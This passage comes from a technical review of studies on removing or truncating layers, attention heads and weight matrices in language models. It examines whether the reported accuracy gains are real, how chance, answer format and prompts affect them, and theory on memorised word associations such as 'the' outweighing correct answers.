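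| Winogrande (what a word refers to) | 53.8 → 54.1 (4) | 62.0 → 67.3 (3) | 53.2 → 54.3 (10) | 51.6 → 53.1 (5) |
| BIG-Bench (true/false logic) | 77.2 → 85.6 (5) | 79.2 → 81.6 (6) | 70.4 → 75.4 (9) | 67.4 → 75.0 (9) |
| GSM8K-Hard (word problems) | 39.0 → 59.0 (1) | 43.8 → 61.8 (2) | 24.0 → 33.0 (2) | 32.0 → 39.0 (1) |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 25.4 → 28.2 (2) | 31.0 → 38.2 (2) | 19.0 → 28.0 (1) | 21.0 → 26.1 (2) |

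Every score in the table rose. Removing only Llama's third layer raised its accuracy from 39% to 59% on GSM8K-Hard, a set of school word problems that each give more than five pieces of information. Most of Llama's gains on the multiple-choice tasks came from deleting layers in the last 14 of its 32, which resembles the pattern Sharma and colleagues found with LASER. The third layer is an exception because it comes early in the network. It seems to interfere with solving word problems, but removing early layers brought Llama's accuracy on commonsense tasks close to zero.

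Naim and colleagues looked for an explanation by estimating how much information about the correct answer the residual stream carries after each layer. The estimate fell sharply at several layers, some of which TALE had deleted. But deleting every layer with a sharp fall made the model perform very badly, so a fall in this estimate does not reliably identify a harmful layer.

### Choosing layers without measuring accuracy

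Many pruning methods never look at accuracy on a particular task. One common rule removes the layers that change the residual stream least. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, give the score that a method called ShortGPT assigns to each layer:

Block Influence = 1 − average cosine similarity between the layer's input and output vectors

ShortGPT scores each layer as one minus the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output vectors, and removes the lowest-scoring layers first. A layer that barely turns the vector scores close to zero. The score doesn't measure how the change affects the answer, so ShortGPT may remove a layer whose small change is essential and keep one whose large change is harmful.

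When Naim and colleagues replaced TALE's accuracy test with cosine similarity, the search deleted two of Llama's layers and accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 79.5% to 58.5%. They report similar drops when layers are chosen by perplexity, but the table they cite lists perplexities rather than accuracies. Their comparison with BlockPruner, which removes attention and feed-forward blocks according to perplexity, is more relevant. With about 10% of Llama 2 13B removed, accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 73.0% to 43.5% under BlockPruner but rose to 77.3% under TALE.

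Wang and colleagues ranked the layers of Llama 3.1 8B on three kinds of text by Block Influence, which is based on the similarity between a layer's input and output. The ten layers ranked most expendable were always between layers 19 and 29, so this measure would not have led anyone to the third layer.

### Studies in which removal does damage

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from three of the models on which TALE had succeeded (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). They tested the models on the full GSM8K set of maths word problems, Python programming and summarising news articles. A few layers, including early ones in Qwen and some deeper ones in Llama, could be removed with minimal effect. Removing certain others sharply reduced performance in mathematics and programming but usually did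 little harm to summarisation.

Some of the errors are elementary. For example, a model with missing layers set up a problem about chickens correctly but then calculated 32 × 6 as 364. Shrestha and colleagues tested whether such models can still calculate without writing a long answer by asking for a single digit, as in "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" Intact Qwen ranked the correct digit first 96% of the time, compared with 37% when seven of its 28 layers were removed. Its accuracy at supplying a missing closing bracket in a line of Python fell from 85% to 40%. Further training on answers written by the intact model raised these figures to only 74% and 49.5%.

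Shrestha and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, to classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from intact Qwen and 100 from the shortened, retrained version. About two-thirds were errors of logic in both samples, while errors involving only arithmetic rose from 14 to 23. They conclude that calculation accounts for a larger share of the failures after pruning. That is true, but reasoning also got much worse. The shortened model answered 29.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 89.4% for the intact model, so if the samples are representative, errors of logic rose from about 7% of all answers to about 47%.

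Wang and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, two models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They removed layers by ShortGPT's rule, by taking them from near the end of the model, or by merging neighbouring layers. They let the models reason for up to 8,192 tokens. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B averaged 43% to 48% accuracy with one layer removed, but 14% to 18% with two.

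With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B roughly matched or slightly exceeded the original model on a set of graduate-level science questions. The other model, s1.1-7B, was more fragile, and removing just one layer made longer reasoning much less useful.

The shortened models often got stuck repeating themselves. One found that the prime number it needed was 17, then repeated the same statement about divisibility until it reached its length limit. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least ten times. When they used ShortGPT's rule on Qwen3-8B, the share of looping answers rose from 10% to 40% with one layer removed and to 100% with two. Retraining nearly eliminated the word-for-word loops, but the models still kept repeating themselves in different words, and their accuracy on long problems did not recover.

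### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they use different rules for when to stop removing layers. TALE returns the best model it has found, and the candidates include the intact model, so the result cannot be worse than the original on the validation questions. The studies that found damage mostly removed a fixed number of layers, regardless of the effect on performance.

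Shrestha and colleagues also tried a greedy rule almost identical to TALE's, using accuracy on GSM8K training questions to choose which layers to remove from Qwen. But they continued until they had removed seven layers, and Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89.4% to 2.1%. Training the pruned model on the intact model's solutions to GSM8K problems raised its accuracy to 65.2% at best. Choosing layers by accuracy evidently doesn't prevent a large drop if the search has to keep removing them.

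Stopping early does not fully explain TALE's gains. With only two layers removed greedily and some retraining afterwards, Qwen and Llama each scored slightly lower, at about 94% of their original GSM8K scores, while TALE reported gains of 18 and 20 points for the same two models on the harder problems.

The intact models also had very different scores. Llama 3.1 8B got 79.3% on GSM8K in the tests by Shrestha and colleagues, but 39% in those by Naim and colleagues. Harder questions must explain some of this gap, but the answer format may also matter. Naim and colleagues asked for complete step-by-step reasoning, followed by the final number after a marker, and cut the answer off at 200 tokens. A problem with more than five premises could easily need more than that, and a solution that stops before the final number is likely to be marked wrong.

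Removing a layer could then raise the score simply by making the answers shorter. This is a conjecture, because Naim and colleagues do not report answer lengths, but another of their results fits it well. With eight worked examples in the prompt, intact Llama scored 60.67% on GSM8K-Hard, slightly more than the 59% it had reached without its third layer, and no removal raised that score further. Worked examples show a model how long its answer should be and how to present it. They may also help it reason, so the result does not prove that format was the problem.

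A second set of results in *TELL-TALE*, from a different division of the data, is harder to interpret. Removing one layer again raised Llama's score on GSM8K-Hard by about 20 points, but this time from 15.07% to 37.08%. The intact Llama's score differed by 24 points between the two sets, more than the gain from removing the layer, and the intact Qwen's differed by 36. Many scores in the second set are multiples of 1/89, which suggests a test of only 89 questions. Even with so few, the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain differences this large, so the prompts or the scoring probably changed too.

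The multiple-choice tasks have a similar problem. Naim and colleagues allowed one token for the answer, so a model that began with "The" instead of a letter would get no credit. Intact Lucie scored 13% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. It must often have failed to produce a valid letter, and at least part of its rise to 54% probably reflects a change in how it began its answers. The scoring method also affected Llama, which got 53.8% on Winogrande when it had to write the answer but 75.9% when Naim and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the options.

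Some gains remain when a model is tested by comparing probabilities and does not have to write anything. On this kind of test, Llama improved by 3.0 points on Winogrande, 4.4 on CommonsenseQA and 5.2 on BoolQ after losing three to six layers. These gains are smaller than the one on GSM8K-Hard and closer to most of those that Nguyen and colleagues got by removing heads. On MATH500, deleting a layer still raised Llama's score from 44% to 49% when the prompt included worked examples.

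Format had much less influence in the studies that found damage. In the sample of 100 wrong answers from intact Qwen, 18 were failures of formatting or answer extraction. Qwen got only 10.6% of the questions wrong, so an ablation that fixed all such failures would have raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. Wang and colleagues had another language model judge the answers, which also reduces the effect of format.

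Long reasoning is also a harder test for a damaged model. Suppose, for illustration, that removing a layer lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99.9% to 99.5%. The chance of making no mistake then falls from 99% to 95% over ten steps, but from 82% to 37% over 200. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, but Wang and colleagues found that s1.1-7B checked its work less often after losing layers. This model is a retrained version of Qwen2.5 7B, which gained 7 points on MATH500 under TALE when its answers were limited to 200 tokens. Removing a layer made s1.1-7B worse on the same 500 problems, which it could reason about at much greater length.

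The rule for choosing layers differed too, since none of Wang and colleagues' three methods used accuracy. But they also removed every layer of both models, one at a time, and found that almost all of them contributed to performance on the competition problems. With 30 problems, one answer is worth more than three points, so the test could not have detected small gains. Still, the results make a 20-point gain from removing an overlooked layer unlikely.

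None of these studies changes one condition at a time, so it is unclear how much of Llama's 20-point gain depends on the harder questions, the prompt or the 200-token limit. Shrestha and colleagues tested Llama on the full GSM8K, removing its layers one by one, and mention no comparable gain, which suggests that the gain depends heavily on those conditions. There is no such comparison for heads. Nguyen and colleagues ran SmolLM3 with its extended reasoning switched off, so it is unknown whether the heads that hurt its arithmetic would still do so if the model could work through a calculation first.

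## Are the accuracy gains real, and what do they cost?

The searches for helpful truncations and for harmful attention heads each compare hundreds of candidates on a single set of questions. With that many candidates, at least one will almost certainly beat the intact model by chance, even if none of them helps. Even a gain that recurs on new questions may come from a change in how the model presents its answers, without any improvement in its knowledge or reasoning.

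### How luck produces a best head

Suppose a model has 576 attention heads, and removing any one of them has no real effect on its ability. Removal still disturbs the calculation a little, so some borderline answers change. Assume that each removal flips 4% of 2,000 answers between right and wrong, that each flip is equally likely to go either way, and that the flips are independent across heads.

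Each removal then flips 80 answers. The average net change is zero, and its standard deviation, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is √80 ≈ 8.9 answers, or 0.45 percentage points. The largest of 576 results lies about 3.1 standard deviations above the average, so removing the head with the best result will appear to add about 1.4 points by chance. Removing the three heads with the best results would appear to add about 3.8 points if their effects added up.

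The numbers of heads and questions match the search that Nguyen and colleagues ran on two of their models, but the 4% flip rate is an assumption. A rate of 16% would double the apparent gains. However, many heads probably flip the same borderline questions, which would make their scores rise and fall together and the best score less extreme.

If removing a head improved accuracy on the first 2,000 questions only by chance, the expected gain on any other questions is zero. Chance in the search therefore cannot explain the gains that Sharma and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues report on held-out data.

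### How much a test score varies by chance

A held-out score varies by chance, by an amount that depends on the size of the test. If a removal flips a fraction f of n answers at random, the standard deviation of the net change is √(f × n) answers. The table applies this formula to six of the twelve results from Nguyen and colleagues, at flip rates of 4% and 10%. They report only net gains, so the true flip rates are unknown.

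| Model and task | Test questions | Net gain in correct answers | Standard deviations at 4% flips | Standard deviations at 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, programming | 500 | 8 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, programming | 500 | 9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, programming | 500 | 26 | impossible | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, arithmetic | 1,000 | 14 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, BoolQ | 3,270 | 70 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
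| SmolLM3, HellaSwag | 10,042 | 130 | 6.5 | 4.1 |

SmolLM3's gain of 8 programming problems is weak evidence. If the removal flipped 4% of the answers but had no real effect on accuracy, a gain at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. At a 10% flip rate, it would occur about one time in six. The gain on HellaSwag is smaller in percentage points (1.3 compared with 1.6) but is much stronger evidence. The net gain there is 130 answers, which is more than two standard deviations above zero unless the removal flipped at least about 42% of the answers.

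The 4% figure cannot be right in every case, because Llama's net gain of 26 on the programming test requires at least 26 changed answers, or 5.2% of the test. The twelve results are also more convincing together than separately. If none of the removals had a real effect, all twelve scores would rise by luck about once in 4,096 times.

Chance cannot explain LASER's largest gains. GPT-J gained 10.9 points on CounterFact, whose test portion has over 52,000 questions. Its 0.7-point gain on TruthfulQA is less certain. That is a net gain of about 33 correct answers out of 4,700, or 1.5 standard deviations if 10% of the answers switched between right and wrong.

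### When accuracy and loss disagree

GPT-J's accuracy on Bios Gender rose from 70.9% to 97.5% under LASER, but its log-loss worsened from 3.86 to 4.20. This can happen because the two measures depend on different probabilities. Sharma and colleagues count a prediction as accurate whenever the correct word, "male" or "female", is more probable than the other. The log-loss depends on the correct word's probability among all the tokens GPT-J could produce.

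For example, suppose the correct word is "female", and the intact model gives it a probability of 2.0% and "male" 2.5%. After truncation, the probabilities fall to 1.5% and 0.5%. The answer is now right, but the loss has risen from 3.91 to 4.20. The actual losses correspond to a typical probability for the correct word of 2.1% before truncation and 1.5% after. GPT-J got much better at ranking the two words, but it would probably write neither if it continued the sentence freely.

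Loss got worse in six of LASER's 24 combinations of model and task, and all six involved tasks with a fixed list of labels. On the three tasks with open-ended answers, loss improved for every model. On CounterFact, GPT-J's typical probability for the correct answer roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.6%. This makes it more convincing that the CounterFact gain reflects a shift toward the right answer, although the probability is still very low.

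Truncation also made GPT-J worse at predicting ordinary text. When Sharma and colleagues truncated an input matrix, the model's perplexity on the Pile rose from 4.8 to 5.0. Truncating an output matrix raised it to 4.9. The larger increase means the typical probability the model assigned to the correct next token fell by about 4%.

That small loss affects everything the model writes, while the gain is limited to one kind of question. Sharma and colleagues suggest that adjusting the model's temperature, a setting that makes all its predictions more or less confident, might reverse the loss. If so, the truncated model would have lost little information about which words come next. A large loss on a rare skill may also barely change an average over ordinary text, so a small rise in perplexity does not show that other abilities are intact.

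### A change in label preference

A model choosing between two labels can have a constant bias toward one of them, regardless of the input. Suppose the logit of "female" minus the logit of "male" is +2 from the evidence in a woman's biography and −2 from the evidence in a man's, but the model also adds −3 to this difference for every biography. The totals are −1 and −5, so the model always answers "male". An ablation that removed only the −3 would raise accuracy to 100% without making the model any better at extracting evidence from biographies. Adding 3 to the logit of "female" would have the same effect without removing anything.

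GPT-J's gain on Bios Gender could be of this kind. The truncated model's score of 97.5% shows that it uses the biography, but the intact model may have extracted the same evidence and still answered wrongly because of a strong bias toward one word. Sharma and colleagues do not test for this. One test would be to choose the best constant correction for the intact model on the validation questions, then measure how much of the gap to 97.5% it closes on the test questions.

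Judging by the scores, some models may have given every question the same label on TruthfulQA, and possibly on epistemic reasoning too. On TruthfulQA, RoBERTa scored 56.2% both before and after truncation, and Llama 2 rose from 50.5% to 56.2% while its loss got worse. Counting how often each model answered "true" would show whether it gave the same label every time.

Changing the instructions about how to answer can affect a model's accuracy as much as an ablation. In *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-Time Versatility of LLMs*, Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026) had models answer MMLU exam questions by writing out the text of the chosen option. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to copy the option word for word raised its accuracy by 12 points, from 37.7% to 49.7%. Deleting a layer from the same model with TALE raised its MMLU accuracy by 5.0 points.

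Scoring a model by comparing the probabilities it gives the answer options avoids most formatting failures, but it can also hide damage. MindSkip, which skips some of a model's attention blocks to save computation, barely changed Llama 3 8B's published score when it was measured this way (65.1%, compared with 65.3% without it). When Štefánik and colleagues applied MindSkip to seven other models that had to generate the answer, their scores fell by 8 to 59 points.

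### Gains that disappear with a better prompt

Chen and colleagues tested LASER on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, with one, two, four or the standard eight worked examples in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after truncation for Microsoft's Phi-3 and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
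| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

Truncation made all three models more accurate with one or two examples in the prompt and less accurate with four or eight. GSM8K's standard test has 1,319 problems, so Llama's gains of 0.7 to 1.4 points are only 9 to 18 problems and could be chance. Phi-3's gain of 10.1 points with one example is about 133 problems, far too many to be chance. But giving the intact Phi-3 a second example improved its accuracy more, by 16.2 points.

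Chen and colleagues suggest that truncation may help by removing misleading word associations. The examples in the prompt may have much the same effect, or they may show the model how to set out a solution. In either case, they leave little for truncation to fix, while its drawbacks remain. Chen and colleagues also note that a longer prompt takes more computation, so truncation could still be useful where prompts have to be short. But the gain from truncation is much weaker evidence of what the model can do if a few examples produce a larger one.

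### Searching for a path when the answer is known

Accuracy rises much more when each question gets its own version of the network. In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) searched for a path through a model's layers for each question, skipping some blocks of one to four layers and repeating others. The search ran up to 200 trials per question and used the correct answer to judge each path. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights rose from 27.8% to 75.4% when the search could only skip layers, and to 95.8% when it could also repeat them.

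These figures count a question as solved if the search finds any path that gives the right answer. If a question has four options and each path is an independent random guess, the chance that at least one of k paths is right is 1 − (3/4)ᵏ, which reaches 95.8% with eleven paths. Real paths often give the same answer, so eleven of them amount to fewer than eleven independent guesses, but the search has many more than eleven paths available.

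All six models in the experiment reached exactly 95.8% on ARC-Easy, from starting scores between 24.8% and 76.0%. This suggests that the questions or the scoring limited accuracy, for example if no output could count as correct on 21 of the 500 questions. Lucky guesses are less likely on open-ended maths problems, and the gains there were smaller. At the hardest of five levels, skipping layers raised the same Llama model's score from 1.4% to 8.2%, and both skipping and repeating layers raised it to 25.6%.

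The search shows that a path to the right answer exists, but someone using the model doesn't know the answer and so can't tell which path to trust. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, describe the search as a diagnostic tool and train a small separate network to predict a path from the question alone. On the easiest level of the maths problems, the search raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 37.7% to 85.0%. The predicted paths reached 54.6%, compared with 51.1% for the intact model on the same test.

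The scores in that test are all multiples of 1/141, so the gain of 3.5 points is probably five questions. Extra attempts alone raised accuracy much more, from 48.9% to 65.2%, when Li and colleagues drew five answers from the intact model and counted a question as solved if any was right. The predictor helped Qwen2.5 3B much more, raising its score from 17.7% to 46.1%. That gain is too large to be chance, but answer format may again explain part of it, because 17.7% is surprisingly low for a model that got 89.5% on simple arithmetic in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

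Štefánik and colleagues call this kind of search a "multiple-comparisons trap" and measured how much of its success was luck. They used ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few example grids, and offered four possible answers to each. Of 181 puzzles that a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model got wrong, the search found an apparently successful path for 82. They then put the options in three new orders and counted a puzzle only if the answer was right every time, which left 38.

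Only 119 of the 333 successful paths (36%) passed this test. A path that merely favoured the position of the correct answer would fail it, as would most lucky guesses. The pass rate expected from guessing is 1.6%, so some of the paths really did help. All 119 repeated at least one block rather than only skipping layers, so they are better evidence for running some layers twice than for removing any.

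Štefánik and colleagues chose paths without seeing the answer by using the two or three solved examples that come with each puzzle, and the same model's accuracy on 177 new puzzles rose from 27.1% to 42.9%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 69.9%. On MMLU, they chose one path per subject using ten solved questions. The chosen paths beat the intact network for two of seven models and did worse for the other five, by 13 points for Qwen3-8B.

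### Controls for a convincing claim

Checking whether a gain is real first requires enough held-out data. To detect a gain of one point at three standard deviations, a test needs about 3,600 questions if the removal flips 4% of the answers between right and wrong, and 9,000 if it flips 10%. Researchers could report how many answers went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, so that readers don't have to guess the flip rate. They should also repeat the search with different discovery questions to see whether it keeps finding the same component.

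Comparing a removal with random removals of the same size shows whether the choice of component matters. Removing three chosen heads can be compared with removing many random sets of three, and truncating a matrix can be compared with making random changes that disturb it by the same amount. If the random changes also help, as disabling random heads did for BERT on two small datasets, the gain is not evidence that a particular component was harmful. Nguyen and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

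The intact model also needs a good prompt. An ablation search uses hundreds or thousands of solved questions, so the baseline should be able to use the same data. Its prompt should include worked examples and clear instructions about answer format. For tasks with fixed labels, the baseline should also be corrected for any consistent bias toward particular labels.

Finally, the ablated model needs to be tested on other tasks. Li and colleagues (2026) compared their predictor with ShortGPT, the method that removes the layers that change the residual stream least. ShortGPT raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy in 12 of 13 subjects on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions. Accuracy rose from 23.8% to 41.7% in philosophy and from 19.5% to 29.9% in mathematics. But on ASDiv, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, the same method reduced accuracy from 78.4% to 2.3%.

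A model that can no longer solve simple word problems is unlikely to have become better at advanced mathematics. More likely, the intact model often failed to give its exam answers in the expected form, and removing layers happened to correct this. ShortGPT lowered Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy in every subject and on the word problems.

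## Can a memorised word association drown out the right answer?

The pieces that LASER discards from GPT-J often favour words such as "the", and Sharma and colleagues could not explain how these pieces arose during training. In Chen and colleagues' explanation, a model learns early that "the" often follows words like "in", and stores this mostly in its feed-forward layers. It learns later to combine several tokens of the prompt, mostly with attention. Both kinds of layer add to the same logits, so the early association can outweigh the correct answer, and removing part of a feed-forward layer can reverse this.

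Chen and colleagues wrote in the abstract of a 2024 workshop version of their paper, *How Truncating Weights Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, that memorised word associations "may hurt predictions in reasoning tasks". Their 2025 abstract is more modest and focuses on which layers learn what.

### What truncation does to the Madrid prompt

Chen and colleagues gave Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, the prompt "Madrid is located in". They then truncated the feed-forward input matrix in its last layer to 1.25% of the maximum rank. The table gives the probabilities of the intact model's five most likely next tokens.

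| Next token | Intact | Truncated |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

Part of the rise of "Spain" is automatic, because probabilities must add up to one. When "the" and "a" lose most of their probability, every other token gains by a factor of about 2.2 if nothing else changes. "Southern" and "northern" gained by about that much, while "Spain" gained by a factor of 3.8. Truncation therefore favoured "Spain" over other meaningful words, but only by a factor of 1.7 to 2. Relative to the same two words, "the" fell by a factor of 35 to 40, so most of the change came from suppressing "the".

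Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 20 more facts, using prompts such as "The Kremlin is located in", on Pythia models with 1, 1.4 and 2.8 billion weights. Truncating the last layer's input matrix again made "the" much less likely relative to the correct answer. They searched for the best truncation for each model and dataset, and do not mention testing it on separate prompts. The results show that such a truncation exists, but not how reliably it would work on other facts.

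### A task with a built-in distraction

When a model is trained on ordinary text, researchers can't easily tell which of its predictions come from word pairs and which from the wider context. Chen and colleagues therefore designed an artificial task that separates the two. The vocabulary has 65 characters and one extra "noise" token. One character serves as a trigger in every sequence, and each sequence has its own target, drawn at random. Whenever the trigger appears, the next token is the target with probability 1 − α and the noise token with probability α. Each sequence is 256 tokens long and ends with the trigger, and the model must predict the next token.

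Suppose the trigger is "t", the noise token is "#" and the target in this sequence is "m". The sequence contains "tm" in some places and "t#" in others. The model can learn to predict "#" from the last token alone, because "#" follows "t" equally often in every sequence. To predict "m", it has to find earlier occurrences of "t" and copy what followed them. A transformer can do this with two attention layers, in an arrangement called an induction head. The first layer marks each position with the token before it, and the second finds positions right after a "t".

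Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on this task with α = 0.5. Within about five training steps, the model predicted noise with a probability close to 1. It then gradually learned to find the target, and the probability of noise settled at about 0.5. When they removed the second feed-forward layer from the trained model, it gave the target a probability of about 0.98.

This is the strongest evidence for the explanation, because the exact association in the training data is known and the removal almost eliminates it. Removing the first feed-forward layer instead made the model predict noise with high probability, so the benefit depends on which layer is removed and does not come from disturbing the network in general.

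However, where the noise is depends on the network's design. When Chen and colleagues replaced the second feed-forward layer with a single matrix, removing either feed-forward layer helped, and removing the first worked better. They also used ordinary gradient descent to train models with three to seven layers on a harder version of the task, in which the model had to choose the token that had followed the trigger once over another that had followed it twice. Removing the last feed-forward layer improved all of these models.

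### Why the feed-forward layer learns the noise first

The two-layer model is too complicated to analyse fully, so Chen and colleagues prove three theorems about simpler ones. The first theorem covers a model with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer, which is a single matrix with no nonlinearity. Every position already carries the identity of the previous token, so the model doesn't need an earlier attention layer to supply it. The embeddings are at right angles to one another, the trainable weights start at zero, and the vocabulary size N and the sequence length are both large.

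The theorem describes the state of the model after one training step. It concerns the noise token's margin, which is its logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The two layers contribute:

feed-forward margin ≈ η_f × α

attention margin ≈ η_v × α / N

η_f and η_v are the learning rates, which set how far a training step moves each layer's weights. If they are equal and N is 65, the feed-forward layer's contribution is 65 times as large as the other layer's.

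The layers' inputs explain this. Training pushes a token's logit up by the share of examples in which that token came next, minus the probability the model gave it. At the start, the model gives each of the 66 tokens a probability of 0.015. With α = 0.5, the noise token comes next in half the examples, so the push on its logit is about 0.485. Each possible target comes next in less than 1% of the examples, so training pushes its logit down slightly.

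Both layers receive this push, but less of it carries over to a new sequence in the attention layer. Every sequence ends with the trigger, so the feed-forward layer always processes the trigger's vector, and what it learns from one sequence applies in full to the next. The attention layer initially weights all positions equally and passes on an average of the whole sequence. The averages of two random sequences have an overlap (dot product) of about 1/N, so only about that fraction of the push carries over.

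A learning rate N times higher would let the attention layer catch up with the feed-forward layer. But the attention layer would then need on the order of N training sequences to pick out the noise token reliably, while the number the feed-forward layer needs grows only with the logarithm of N.

The theorem covers only a single training step from zero, so it explains which layer learns the association faster at first, but not where the association is stored after long training. It also doesn't explain why late feed-forward layers should matter more than early ones, because the model has only one feed-forward layer.

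### Why attention then favours the target

The second theorem applies once the feed-forward layer gives the noise token exactly the right probability, α. The model then has nothing more to gain from learning about noise, and its remaining error comes from not knowing which token is the target. An earlier trigger helps identify the target only if the target, rather than noise, follows it.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited training data, the next training step moves attention towards the useful positions. The attention scores, which determine how much the layer takes from each position, become higher right after a trigger than elsewhere, by an amount of order 1/N³. Among the positions right after a trigger, those with the target score higher than those with noise, by order 1/N⁴. With N = 65, 1/N⁴ is about 1 in 18 million, so the theorem establishes only the direction in which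 attention begins to move.

The two-layer model developed this pattern in training, and its second attention layer concentrated on targets and avoided noise. Chen and colleagues also trained a model without noise, and its attention went to whatever followed a trigger. After further training with noise, its attention avoided the noise tokens.

The proof requires α to be at most about 0.38, although the experiment used 0.5. A related argument about the earliest phase of training depends on noise being rarer than the other tokens, and Chen and colleagues warn that the result would reverse if noise were more common. This seriously limits how far the argument applies to English, where "the" is the most common word.

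### Where the noise goes without a feed-forward layer

If a model has no feed-forward layers, its attention matrices must store both the noise and the rule for copying the target. The third theorem shows how the two can be stored separately in one matrix. The theorem's model is a single matrix that takes one of two targets as input and produces a logit for each of three outputs, the two targets and the noise token. Its weights start at zero, its embeddings are at right angles to each other, and training continues indefinitely in infinitely small steps.

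Singular value decomposition splits the trained matrix into a sum of two pieces. One raises the logit of the correct target and lowers that of the other target. The second shifts both targets' logits equally relative to noise. Chen and colleagues prove that for α between 0.2 and 0.4, keeping only the larger piece makes the probability of noise shrink towards zero in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the training time. When both pieces are kept, that probability stays at α.

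For example, suppose α is 0.3 and training has reached the point where the larger piece adds 6 to the correct target's logit. The formulas in the proof then give these values:

| Pieces kept | Logit of correct target | Logit of other target | Logit of noise | Probability of correct target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4.28 | −7.72 | 3.43 | 0.70 |
| Larger only | 6.00 | −6.00 | 0 | 0.998 |
| Smaller only | −1.72 | −1.72 | 3.43 | 0.006 |

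The smaller piece alone produces noise almost every time, much as some of the discarded directions in GPT-J produce "the". The two singular values in this example are 12 and about 6, so the smaller piece is still an important part of the matrix.

Chen and colleagues note that when the vocabulary is large, whether the noise lies in the smallest piece depends on α, and that ordinary truncation would fail to remove it if it lies elsewhere. When they trained the two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers, truncating an attention matrix to 5% of its rank helped only a little, and truncating it to 1% destroyed the model's performance. The theorem shows that low-rank truncation can separate an association from an answer, but in a small real transformer the effect was much weaker than that of removing a whole feed-forward layer.

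### The order of learning in Pythia

If word pairs are learned first in ordinary training too, the same sequence of events should appear in language models. This can be checked in the Pythia models because their developers saved copies throughout training. Training took 143,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, according to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025).

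Chen and colleagues tested these copies on indirect object identification, the task of naming the person who receives something. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They wrote "a store" where earlier researchers had used "the store", so that the model could not copy "the" from the prompt. They averaged the probabilities that Pythia-1B gave to the two names and to "the" over 100 such sentences with random names.

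| Training step | Tokens seen | Behaviour of Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | All tokens are about equally likely |
| 10 to 1,000 | 20 million to 2 billion | "The" is the usual prediction, and the two names are almost equally likely |
| From about 500 | 1 billion | The correct name begins to rise |
| After 2,000 | 4 billion | The correct name is ahead of both the other name and "the", and truncation begins to help |
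| 14,000 | 28 billion | Truncation raises the odds of the correct name against "the" from 2.3 to 12.3 |

The early rise of "the" also occurs with other prompts. Chen and colleagues tested three sizes of Pythia on 30 prepositions and on 40 unfinished sentences that end in a preposition, and "the" became a top prediction after about ten training steps.

Other researchers have found a similar order of learning. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) measures how well Pythia-12B predicts artificial text that preserves only how often one token follows another. Only after step 8,000 did the model begin to predict later parts of a sequence better than earlier ones, which indicates that it had started to learn from the sequence itself. The model and text differ from those in the Madrid experiments, so the step numbers are not directly comparable.

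The odds of 2.3 mean that the intact model already gave the correct name a higher probability than "the" on average, so the answer was not being drowned out in the typical sentence. Truncation raised the name's share of their combined probability from 70% to 92%. This improvement also depends on comparing the name with "the". *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses the more common test of whether a model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", and lowering the logit of "the" would not change that result.

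On the Madrid prompt, truncating the model at training step 14,000 raised the odds of "Spain" against "the" from 0.16 to 11.3. These odds almost exactly match the probabilities given earlier, so those probabilities probably describe a model about a tenth of the way through training. In the fully trained Pythia-1B and its smaller relative with 410 million weights, truncation still lowered the probability of "the" on the name task, while the correct name stayed likely.

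Predictions of "the" came first in training, but showing that the late feed-forward layers learned it first would require truncating or testing individual layers throughout the early steps. If one layer held a general rule that "the" follows prepositions, the same truncation should work best for both facts and names, but the best truncation of Pythia-1B was in the last of its 16 layers for facts and in the 11th for names.

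### Is "the" a mistake?

In the artificial task, noise follows half of the triggers in the training data, so the best a model can do is give noise a probability of 0.5. Removing the feed-forward layer appears to help because Chen and colleagues set α to zero for the test, which makes the target always the right answer. The table compares the log-loss under both conditions, assuming that the intact model gives noise and the right answer a probability of exactly one half each.

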